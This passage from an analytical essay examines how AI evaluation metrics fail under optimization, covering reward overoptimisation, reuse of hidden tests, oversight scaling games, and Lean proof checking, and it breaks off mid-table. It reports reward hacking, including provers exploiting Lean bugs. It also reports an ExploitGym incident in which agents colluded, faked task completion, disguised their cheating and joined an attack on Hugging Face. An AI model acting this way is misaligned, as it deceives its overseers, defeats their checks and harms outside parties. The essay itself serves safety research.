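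In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran this loop four times on a small chatbot. They replaced the human judges with a much larger scorer, which also defined the goal, so they could measure the goal directly. Exploitation shrank from round to round, but the gains faded after three rounds, and every variant still showed a small amount of exploitation after the fourth. Keeping the judgements from all earlier rounds worked far better than the alternatives. Restarting each round from the original model was also robust, while models that carried on from an earlier round often failed to recover from early exploitation.

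Developers can also revise the scorer during training. *Cooper* (2025) compares a frozen scorer with one updated alongside the model, using mathematics problems. With the frozen scorer, the model's test accuracy fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while its training reward jumped to nearly the maximum. With the updated scorer, accuracy reached 58.05%.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, leave the scorer alone and add penalties to it. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent outputs with their scores, looks for bad habits that the scorer seems to reward, and can write one new penalty. A smaller model then checks every output against the current list and subtracts points. The researchers judged the results on outside benchmarks that they did not use for training:

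| Task | Scorer alone, best | Scorer alone, final | With penalties, best | With penalties, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Story writing | 58.9 | 54.8 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised peak quality and cut the later decline by more than half, but did not eliminate it. Without penalties, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the scorer on the habits they had discovered, but the model still learned to exploit it.

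Wang and colleagues warn that a model and its evaluator adapt to each other and may end up with the same blind spots. Each revision pushes the model to drop only the exploits that the reviser can detect. For example, if human judges cannot tell a confident guess from real knowledge, every new round of judgements will reward confident guessing.

### How a hidden test wears out

Hiding the test data stops a model from memorizing the answers, but every published score reveals a little about them. Suppose an automated researcher tries k methods that have no effect, and each score has normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. Because of the optimizer's curse, the highest-scoring method will appear to beat the baseline by an average of up to s√(2 ln k). For k = 150, this upper bound is 3.2s, and the average is about 2.6s if the errors are independent. On a test with 500 private items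 and a true score of 80%, s is about 1.8 percentage points, so the highest-scoring of 150 useless methods would appear to improve the score by an average of nearly 5 points.

The damage is much greater if the optimizer uses earlier scores to construct later submissions. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple attack on a test with hidden yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each surviving submission agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden answers, the expected scores are roughly as follows:

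| Random submissions | Best single submission | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 52.1% | 54.4% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 53.0% | 81% |

The attacker has learned nothing about the task, and would still score 50% on new questions.

Using fresh questions in each round undoes the damage, but it leaves fewer questions per round. A developer with 4,000 questions could use a different 400 in each of ten rounds, and the noise in each round would be about three times as large as with the full set.

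### Hidden tests that last longer

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Scores can improve by that margin only a limited number of times, so most submissions reveal very little to the attacker.

The Ladder guarantees that the published best score stays close to the true best so far, however the participant chooses submissions. With k submissions and n hidden items, its error grows at most roughly as (log k / n)^(1/3), while an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow as √(k/n). Going from a thousand submissions to a million can multiply the ordinary leaderboard's error by about 32, but raises the limit on the Ladder's error by only about a quarter. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below about √(log k / n).

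The simplest version assumes that each participant has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of hidden items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A hundred AI agents that each get their own feedback and share it could therefore require a hundred times as many items.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a similar guarantee for more general questions. An analyst has open access to a training set but can consult a hidden set only through a program. For each question, such as how often a model answers correctly, the program compares the averages on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training average, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden data. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden average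 with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, it stops responding.

The number of questions can grow exponentially with n, as long as the number that overfit the training set grows more slowly than n². Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can accurately answer more than about n² questions from an adversary who knows the population the data came from. Dwork and colleagues avoid this limit by counting only questions that overfit against the budget, and Blum and Hardt avoid it by promising accuracy only for the best score.

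Hidden tests may also last longer in ordinary use than the attack suggests. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting even on the standard leaderboard of a real competition with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams. They suggest that people who use a hidden test only to check whether their latest attempt is clearly better are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

Both guarantees assume that the hidden items are an independent random sample from the population that matters. They protect against overfitting to a finite sample but not against a badly defined score. The Ladder would correctly report full marks for a model that evades every MASK question. The guarantees also don't cover behaviour outside the test population, which matters if a model recognizes tests and acts differently elsewhere.

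### An evaluator that grows with the optimizer

Revising or hiding a metric helps little if the evaluator is too weak to judge what it sees. In his talk *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, Noam Brown presents a proposal by another AI researcher, Stephen McAleer, for making evaluators stronger. One model learns to tell exploits from honest work while another learns to produce exploits that fool it. Developers would use more computing power to train both models as they used more for the agents they want to evaluate. They would then use the resulting grader to train those agents and to monitor them afterwards.

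In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a version of this contest around a frozen scorer. One model searched for the scorer's weaknesses, and an auditor learned to detect exploits from the scorer's internal representations. An auditor trained on one type of task helped suppress exploits on others. But a model trained to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, so exploitation transferred too.

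McAleer expects capable agents to outsmart weaker monitors. Brown is less sure, because monitoring a task can be easier than doing it. Whether a weaker monitor is good enough depends on how quickly each side improves with more capability and computing power.

### Attack and defence as computing power grows

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured this mainly on classifiers, such as spam filters, using models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. The main attack adds ten tokens (short fragments of text) to an input and keeps changing them until the classifier gives the wrong answer. To defend a classifier, the researchers attacked its current version, added 200 attacked examples to a pool, trained the classifier on a mix of examples from the pool and ordinary ones, and repeated the process.

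Five rounds of this training cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20% on several tasks, and more rounds brought it below 5%. But an attacker can also use more computing power. For every model size tested, when the defender doubled the computing power used for this training, the attacker needed less than double to keep succeeding 2% of the time. If the computing power the attacker needed rose with the square root of the defender's, for example, the attacker could offset a hundredfold increase in the defender's computing power with a tenfold increase.

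The trend across model sizes is more favourable to the defender. Larger models with this training took more effort to attack relative to the effort of defending them, and if this continues the defender will eventually have the advantage. Size alone was not enough, since before the defensive training a spam filter with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

Protection also depended on how closely a new attack resembled the old ones. The classifiers had been trained against text added at the end of an input. When the attacker inserted the text nine-tenths of the way through, larger classifiers kept most of their protection, but no classifier reliably withstood text added at the beginning. A metric that developers revise in response to known exploits may likewise remain vulnerable to different ones. The evidence about training is indirect, however, because the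 attacker searched for individual inputs instead of training a model to exploit the classifier.

### How far an evaluator can fall behind

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the gap between the two sides directly. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from getting away with something. They rated each model's skill in both roles with Elo scores, the system used in chess, and related these to its general ability, measured by its Elo score on a public chatbot ranking. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points above the overseer in general ability. In chess, a player with that advantage is expected to score about ten points in eleven games.

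| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The debate result is barely better than guessing, which would succeed half the time. The other rates are low even though the estimates allow for chains of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one.

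A chain of checks helps only when the overseer has the easier job. Suppose the overseer and the opponent each gain one point of skill for each point of general ability, and the overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent. A single check on an opponent 400 points more able succeeds 50% of the time. If two checks each cover a gap of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. Without the initial advantage, the single check succeeds 9% of the time and the chain of two succeeds 6% of the time.

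In three of the games, overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did. Backdoor Code was the exception, but only because more capable models more often planted flaws that worked. Their working flaws were no harder to detect than those of less capable models. These results support using an evaluator that keeps pace with the optimizer, but not one that falls far behind, which is the danger Garrabrant's idea of relative scale describes. The games are simplified and the models were instructed to deceive, so the percentages are not forecasts for real systems.

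### Whether a revision rule is a fixed metric at a higher level

A sceptic can object that a revision rule chosen in advance is itself a fixed metric. Suppose developers retrain a scorer every month on whatever human judges prefer. The scorer changes, but the rule always rewards what the judges prefer, including mistakes they cannot detect. An optimizer working against the whole sequence of scorers therefore still has a fixed target. The experiment by Wolf and colleagues could not reveal this problem, because the model that supplied the judgements also defined the goal.

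A gap can remain, as the objection shows, but an optimizer may not reach it. Revision removes the errors that judges can recognize, so it may leave fewer exploits than any single scorer would. The revision rule may also be under much less optimization pressure than each scorer. If developers restart from the original model every round, training optimizes only against the current scorer, and only developers' choices between rounds put pressure on the rule as a whole. This protection is lost if the model understands the rule and behaves well whenever its outputs might lead to a revision.

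A fixed rule does not necessarily fail under optimization. The Ladder never changes its rule, and its guarantee holds against every strategy for choosing submissions, but the guarantee covers only sampling error. Developers can also change the revision rule itself in ways nobody planned. The optimizer then has no fixed target, but developers have no fixed procedure to prove anything about and have to rely on their own judgement at each change.

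### Whether anyone notices the exploit

Developers can revise a metric in response to an exploit only if someone notices the exploit. In the counselling experiment by Baldo and colleagues, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60% without penalties, and it rose in the same way with penalties until one explicitly covered that opening.

That habit was harmless and easy to see. A rare exploit is much harder to catch. The method samples 32 outputs across 16 prompts and proposes a penalty only if a habit appears in outputs for at least two of the prompts. If outputs were independent, a habit present in 10% of them would meet this condition in about 84% of checks, and one present in 1% would meet it in about 4%. Over the 40 checks in a full training run, the rarer habit would still have about an 80% chance of meeting the condition at least once. An exploit that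 appears once in a million outputs would almost certainly never meet it.

Adversarial search is a partial answer, because it looks for exploits before ordinary training makes them common. But Brown points out that McAleer's contest needs a known correct answer to tell whether the grader has been fooled. Developers could train a grader on tasks with known answers and hope its skill transfers to tasks without them. When grading honesty, they can check a model's statements of fact this way, but not whether it has disclosed everything relevant.

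### When one failure is too many

Revising a metric also depends on developers being able to learn from its failure. Engels and colleagues write that people "may only get one chance" to control or align the first superhuman systems. If a system escapes control after a metric wrongly rated it safe, it will be too late for a better metric to help.

Developers can reply that they can improve metrics without waiting for the most dangerous failures. They can test metrics on weaker models, or let stronger ones try to exploit them in closed environments, and fix what they find before release. This works for exploits that appear early enough and in a form people can recognize, but not for those that a model can carry out only once it reaches a new level of capability, or that it uses only outside the test.

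The risk also accumulates when developers repeat the process for each new generation of systems. If every check has an independent 1% chance of a permanent failure, the chance of having avoided one falls to half after about 69 checks, or after about seven if the chance of failure is 10%. Engels and colleagues therefore argue that the time between checks matters as well as the chance of failure, and that policy could reduce how often developers take the risk.

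## The reply that exact checks cannot be gamed

Some metrics measure exactly what they are meant to measure, which leaves no gap for a system to exploit. If a developer asks an AI system for two factors of a 600-digit number, a short program can multiply the answers and compare the result with the original number. A far more capable system might find factors that nobody else could, but it could not pass with wrong ones, so the check can stay fixed and public forever.

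This contradicts premise 1 of the argument from Goodhart's Curse, that a finite metric always differs from the goal somewhere. It also refutes the claim that every fixed metric fails against some optimizer, if the goal is exactly what the program checks.

### What a sound checker guarantees

A checker is sound if everything it accepts has the stated property. An exploit is an output that the checker accepts even though it lacks the property, so a sound checker has no exploits. The probability of an exploit, q, is then zero, and so is the share of exploits among full marks, q/(p + q). Extra draws only improve the chance of finding a real solution.

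Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits how complete a checker can be. It concerns what programs do, such as whether a program ever prints a certain password. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. A procedure that could do this for the password could also determine whether a given program P ever stops. It could check a new program that runs P silently and then prints the password, which happens only if P stops. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine whether every program stops or runs forever.

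The theorem still allows a sound checker that rejects some good programs. A crude one could accept only programs with no print instruction. It would reject many harmless programs, but nothing it accepted could print the password. A more useful checker requires a proof with each program and accepts the program only if every step of the proof is valid. Checking the steps is mechanical, even if finding the proof takes great ability.

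Incompleteness matters if developers optimize the acceptance rate. Here are three invented models that write programs:

| Model | Correct and accepted | Correct but rejected | Wrong | Score | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| B | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Moving from A to B raises the score but lowers the share of correct programs. So even a sound check can fail faithful ranking and continued gain when it is used to score whole models, as expected from Skalse and colleagues' theorem. But the share of correct programs is never lower than the score, so a model that scores 100% writes only correct programs. A developer who discards every program the checker rejects also never uses a wrong one, whichever model wrote it.

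### Machine-checked mathematics

The best working example of an exact check is Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Its core, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all produced by an unreleased model. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

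About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that some of the unformalized results might contain faults. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs that Lean has not checked to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

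It is reasonable to worry that many proofs selected for being convincing will be false. An unreleased OpenAI model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Suppose a model solves 300 of 4,000 problems and writes a convincing but false proof for 3% of the rest. Then 111 of its 411 convincing proofs, or 27%, are false. If the next 4,000 problems are harder and it solves only 30, with the same 3% rate for the rest, about 80% of its convincing proofs for that set will be false. A sound checker would reject all the false proofs in both cases.

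Lean checks whether a proof is valid, not whether anyone can learn from it. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, dismissed some of the manuscripts as AI garbage, and that another mathematician couldn't understand the one on a favourite problem. If training rewards only accepted proofs, it doesn't push a model to make them readable. Wang and Huang's first proposition describes this neglect of unmeasured qualities.

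### Between the statement and what people meant

A proof in Lean establishes a statement written in Lean. It doesn't show that the statement matches what people had in mind, or that the proof matches an accompanying paper.

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, for example, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a chatbot to turn a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1 into Lean code. The statement is true, but their proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot returned a correct Lean proof with the right factors. Lean accepted it, although the argument the chatbot was supposed to translate was wrong.

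They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. One estimate in the paper requires four more derivatives of a function than it bounds, while the corresponding Lean theorem requires five and is therefore weaker. The Lean proof of that theorem also uses a different series. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code doesn't show the paper to be right, not that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, one of the three, believes the code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI said its models might have found two distinct proofs.

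Lean's soundness was never in doubt here. The trouble comes from treating "Lean accepts this code" as if it meant "this paper is correct".

The same confusion affects coding benchmarks, whose tests give an equally clear verdict. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks taken from real software projects. A model receives a description of a problem and changes the code, and its solution counts only if it passes a set of tests that the model doesn't see. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

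- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematics library, while the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

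These flaws affect about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%, not far above the best score at the time, 80.9%. To score much above 84%, a model would have to guess the hidden requirements or already know them. OpenAI found signs that GPT-5.2 already knew some of them. The model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and in its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled the software's release notes. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training.

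OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests again rejected correct solutions, while others let incomplete ones pass. Human reviewers judged that letting incomplete solutions pass was the most common problem in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% in an automated review with a final human judgement.

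The tests were both incomplete, meaning they rejected some correct work, and unsound, meaning they accepted some incorrect work. These faults can compound, because when tests reject correct work, fewer real solutions pass and exploits make up a larger share of what passes.

### Errors in the checker

A checker is a program, so it can have bugs. In Lean, the worst kind of bug lets someone prove a contradiction, from which every other statement follows.

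Lean's developers fixed two such bugs in one week of July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes of Lean (2026). It did not affect comparator, the tool that the developers recommend for checking proofs from people who might cheat. Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance, had used the second bug, which did affect comparator, to "disprove" the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whether repeating a simple rule (halve even numbers, triple odd ones and add one) always leads to 1. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that the false proof passed both Lean and nanoda, an independent checker.

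Nanoda had a bug unrelated to the first, and Kumar's proof exploited both. A second checker, like the median of several metrics, guards against independent, accidental errors, but it offers little protection from someone who looks for a proof that triggers bugs in both checkers.

The code around the kernel can also fail. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a meaningless proof that Lean marked as checked because of a fault in how the software handled text. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that a bug in earlier versions of Lean let a proof search command report success on a theorem that the kernel had never properly checked. At least three proofs claimed for the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Two came from a version with only 7 billion parameters, so a model doesn't need to be especially capable to benefit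 from such a bug.

Training can make these failures common. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* predicts that reinforcement learning will lead provers to any loophole that raises their reward. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes nine ways a prover that had learned to hack its reward got Lean to accept code without a real proof. The prover's developers responded by comparing the structure of each submission with the original problem.

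These bugs are still easier to deal with than the flaws in an honesty benchmark, because nobody needs to debate whether a proof of a contradiction is wrong. A forum post by skybrian, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers as saying they pushed a fix one hour after receiving the report of the second kernel bug. But this also means that Lean survives partly because people revise it. Although the rules of logic stay fixed, the program that applies them depends on someone reporting an exploit instead of using it.

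### The system around the checker

Even a perfect checker needs other software to give it the right input and record its result. An agent that can interfere with that software doesn't have to defeat the checker.

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a secret string called the "flag", which it was supposed to obtain by exploiting a particular vulnerability. The check was exact because it only compared two strings. But the developers wanted to know how the agent had obtained the flag, and they couldn't determine that from the string alone.

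Two members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated what happened with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says the trouble usually began when agents were accidentally given impossible tasks. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They soon worked out how to produce flags without doing the tasks. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read the records of their work, so they looked for ways to make their cheating look legitimate. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

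The investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in learning how the scorer worked, and less in stealing answers. They had only six days at OpenAI and relied on the agents' messages and written reasoning, which may not reveal every motive. Consistent with their conclusion, about 7% of the records they evaluated contained actions that agents had successfully disguised, all on a small scale. This is close to Wang and Huang's conjecture about agents that put effort into weakening their evaluation, though these agents had impossible tasks as a motive, as well as greater capability.

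A mathematical proof is less exposed to this than a flag. It is equally valid whether a model discovered, copied or stole it, so checking it doesn't require knowing where it came from. Developers can run the checker on a separate machine that receives only the proof and holds its own copy of the statement to be proved. To get an invalid proof accepted, an agent would then have to break into that machine or find a bug in the checker. A measurement of a model's behavior can't be isolated as cleanly, because it depends on an accurate record of what the model did.

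### Which safety properties admit a proof

The most ambitious attempt to bring exact checks to AI safety is "guaranteed safe AI". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes three components. A world model represents how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model. The verifier may instead give a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

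Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has since funded work on this approach under the name Safeguarded AI. Proofs may also have become much easier to write. OpenAI said, according to Mint, that its model developed the Navier–Stokes solution in about 88 hours and took another 17 to formalize and verify it. If AI systems can produce proofs this quickly, writing them becomes less of an obstacle, and the quality of the world model and the specification matters more.

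Dalrymple and colleagues state that the guarantee holds relative to the world model. They want the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. If the model allows for everything that can happen, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality. The verifier will also reject some safe plans, because a cautious model includes dangers that don't exist.

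An omission has the opposite effect. Suppose a verifier certifies that the chance of disaster is at most one in a million over 1,000 steps, but the world model leaves out an accident that has a one in 100,000 chance of happening at each step. The true chance of disaster is then about 1%, ten thousand times the certified limit. Search can increase it further if risky shortcuts are profitable, because a system that looks for the most profitable plan the verifier accepts will favour shortcuts whose risks the model omits.

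A post on kirancodes.me (2026) gives a small example from ordinary software. Its author tested lean-zip, a program that handles compressed files and whose core has been proved correct in Lean, and found two bugs. Neither was in the proven code. One was in a part of the program that had no specification, and the other was in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proofs assume works.

Critics object most strongly to the idea of a complete safety specification. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that developers have no mathematical description of what people want, and the same problem applies to narrower goals such as honesty. A formal definition of honesty would have to specify what counts as a model's belief and when silence is misleading. Developers could borrow MASK's definition of belief and try to prove that a model never contradicts its beliefs, but a model that evaded every question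 would still pass, so even a sound proof would leave the gap between metric and goal unchanged.

Scheming, in which a model behaves well only because it expects people to be watching, is even harder to define. It depends on why the model behaves as it does and on what it would do if it could escape notice. Critics argue that nobody can express this as a provable property of a network's parameters.

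Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose, so as to translate it faithfully into a formal language, is in general harder than deciding whether programs stop. This theoretical result gives the critics some support, and ordinary words like "honest" are surely more ambiguous still. But the result applies to the general problem, as Rice's theorem does, and doesn't rule out a good definition of one particular word.

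Supporters of proofs can also choose properties that don't refer to honesty or motives. Suppose an AI system writes a program, and a checker accepts it only with a proof that the program never sends data to another computer. The guarantee is the same whether the system is honest or scheming, because it concerns only the program. Similar proofs could cover which files a program may change or how much current a controller may send to a motor. They would not cover advice the system gives to people, because the harm would depend on what those people did with it.

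Exact checks therefore refute the universal claim that no fixed metric survives optimization by a more capable system. When people can state a goal formally, a sound checker remains reliable however hard a system searches for submissions that pass, and more capable systems make the checker more useful because they can find proofs that people could not. The claim still works as a warning about goals that no one has yet stated formally, including honesty and the absence of hidden aims.

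## Whether validity falls predictably in controlled experiments

If researchers can measure the goal as well as the metric, they may be able to learn from experiments how a particular metric will behave, which they cannot learn from arguments about rare exploits and heavy tails. They could try to forecast whether further optimization, or a more capable optimizer, will help or harm the goal, how large the change will be, and at what point it will start. A developer who knew only the direction of the change would have reason to be careful, but would need a forecast of the starting point to know when to stop optimizing.

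### A measured turning point

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. They replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the goal. They then used the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Using the score of one of these smaller models as the metric, they optimized a language model against it and tracked both scores.

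Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Two formulas fitted the results well:

- Best-of-n sampling: goal = d(a − bd)
- Reinforcement learning: goal = d(a − b ln d)

The goal is measured in standard deviations above its starting average. The number a reflects the early gains, b reflects how quickly the metric's errors overtake them, and both depend on the reward model and the method. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, chosen for illustration, the first formula gives these values:

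| Draws | KL divergence (nats) | d | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 25 | 2.3 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.42 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | −0.15 |

The goal peaks at d = a/(2b), which is 1.5 here, and returns to zero at twice that distance. Optimizing this metric therefore keeps improving the goal up to about 25 draws. Beyond that the gain shrinks, and after about 22,000 draws it becomes a net loss.

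A small error in b moves the peak a long way. The peak would come at about 16 draws if b were 10% higher, and at about 43 if b were 10% lower. But the curve is nearly flat at the top, so a developer who drew 43 samples instead of 25 would lose only about 1% of the gain. A rough forecast is good enough for choosing the number of draws, as long as the curve has the right shape.

Errors matter more in reinforcement learning, where the peak is at ln d = a/b − 1. If a/b is 3, the goal peaks at about 55 nats, but if b is actually 10% lower, the peak is at about 106 nats.

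### What moves the curve

Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models made better metrics. The coefficients changed roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size, except that the coefficient a hardly changed for reinforcement learning. A developer who had measured several small reward models could therefore estimate how high the goal would rise with a larger one.

More training data also improved performance on the goal and reduced the later decline, but the coefficients varied less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance.

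Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for the missing rule using a theoretical model in which the true quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that diverges from its starting point by K nats can gain at most σ√(2K), which explains why early gains grow with the square root of the divergence. The amount of data also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others, so the gain cannot exceed about σ√(2 ln 2M), even if all those answers suit the question. Increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

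They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and metrics of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws. The goal's highest value grew with √(ln M), which explained 97% to 99% of the variation. This relationship still explained about 95% when random noise changed a third of the gold model's verdicts. For the smallest metric, a formula using ln M fitted about equally well.

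This result predicts how high the goal can rise, but not how fast it falls afterwards. The metric in the proof is the best possible estimate of quality given the comparisons, and optimizing it harder never lowers the goal on average. Real reward models are less accurate estimates, which is why the goal peaked and then fell in the experiments.

The curve also depends on the optimization method. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gain, and far more before performance on the goal declined. A turning point measured in nats for one method therefore doesn't predict the turning point for the other. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the goal as stopping earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

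### How far the forecasts reached

Most of these curves describe results that researchers already had, which is easier than forecasting new ones. Gao and colleagues did forecast new results once. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 draws, and it predicted the goal well when they extended the experiment to 60,000 draws.

The forecast covered sixty times as many draws, but the language model and the metric stayed the same. Rare exploits were also unlikely to make the forecast wrong, because a one-in-a-million exploit would appear in only about 6% of selections at 60,000 draws. The test therefore shows that this metric's common errors accumulate predictably, but leaves open whether it also has rarer ones.

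The metric was harder to predict than the goal. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for it, and their fits underestimated how high it would go at large distances. This makes it harder for a developer to estimate in advance how much a metric will overstate performance on the goal, since that requires predicting both scores.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) extended the work to methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and judged the models by how often GPT-4 preferred their summaries to the ones in the dataset. This rate rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point, and many runs did best after only a quarter of the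 training data.

Gao and colleagues' logarithmic formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but so did a quadratic in d, the shape they had used for best-of-n. The two formulas predict different declines after the peak. The quadratic returns to zero at twice the peak's value of d and the logarithmic formula at about 2.7 times, or four times and more than seven times the peak's KL divergence. Data from around the peak can fit both formulas and leave the size of a later loss uncertain.

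Rafailov and colleagues also could not use training statistics to identify the best model. Among models of the same size, a model's accuracy at predicting people's preferences was almost unrelated to the quality of its summaries.

### Other shapes

A rise followed by a fall is common. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it "inevitable" for a broad class of methods that select among a model's outputs, including best-of-n. But as Wahi notes, the same analysis allows four shapes under different conditions: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement.

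An invented example produces all four. A model gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time, a showy answer 9% of the time and a strange one 1% of the time. The metric ranks strange answers highest and ordinary ones lowest. What happens to the goal depends on how good each kind of answer really is:

| True value (ordinary, showy, strange) | 1 draw | 10 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 2.00 |
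| 0, 1, −1 | 0.08 | 0.46 | −1.00 |
| 0, −1, −2 | −0.11 | −0.75 | −2.00 |
| 0, −1, 1 | −0.08 | −0.46 | 1.00 |

The scores and the KL divergence are the same in every row, so a developer can't use either to tell which row applies. Measuring the goal at ten draws would separate the first two rows from the last two. But the goal is still rising in both of the first two at that point, and only one of them ends in disaster. A curve fitted to early results predicts later ones only if the errors that matter later have already begun to appear.

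### Abrupt changes as agents grow

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied the optimizer instead of the metric. They gave agents nine flawed metrics across four simulated tasks and made the agents' neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger. A formula in each simulation defined the goal.

| Task | Flawed metrics | Goal fell with larger agents | Fell abruptly |
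|---|---|---|---|
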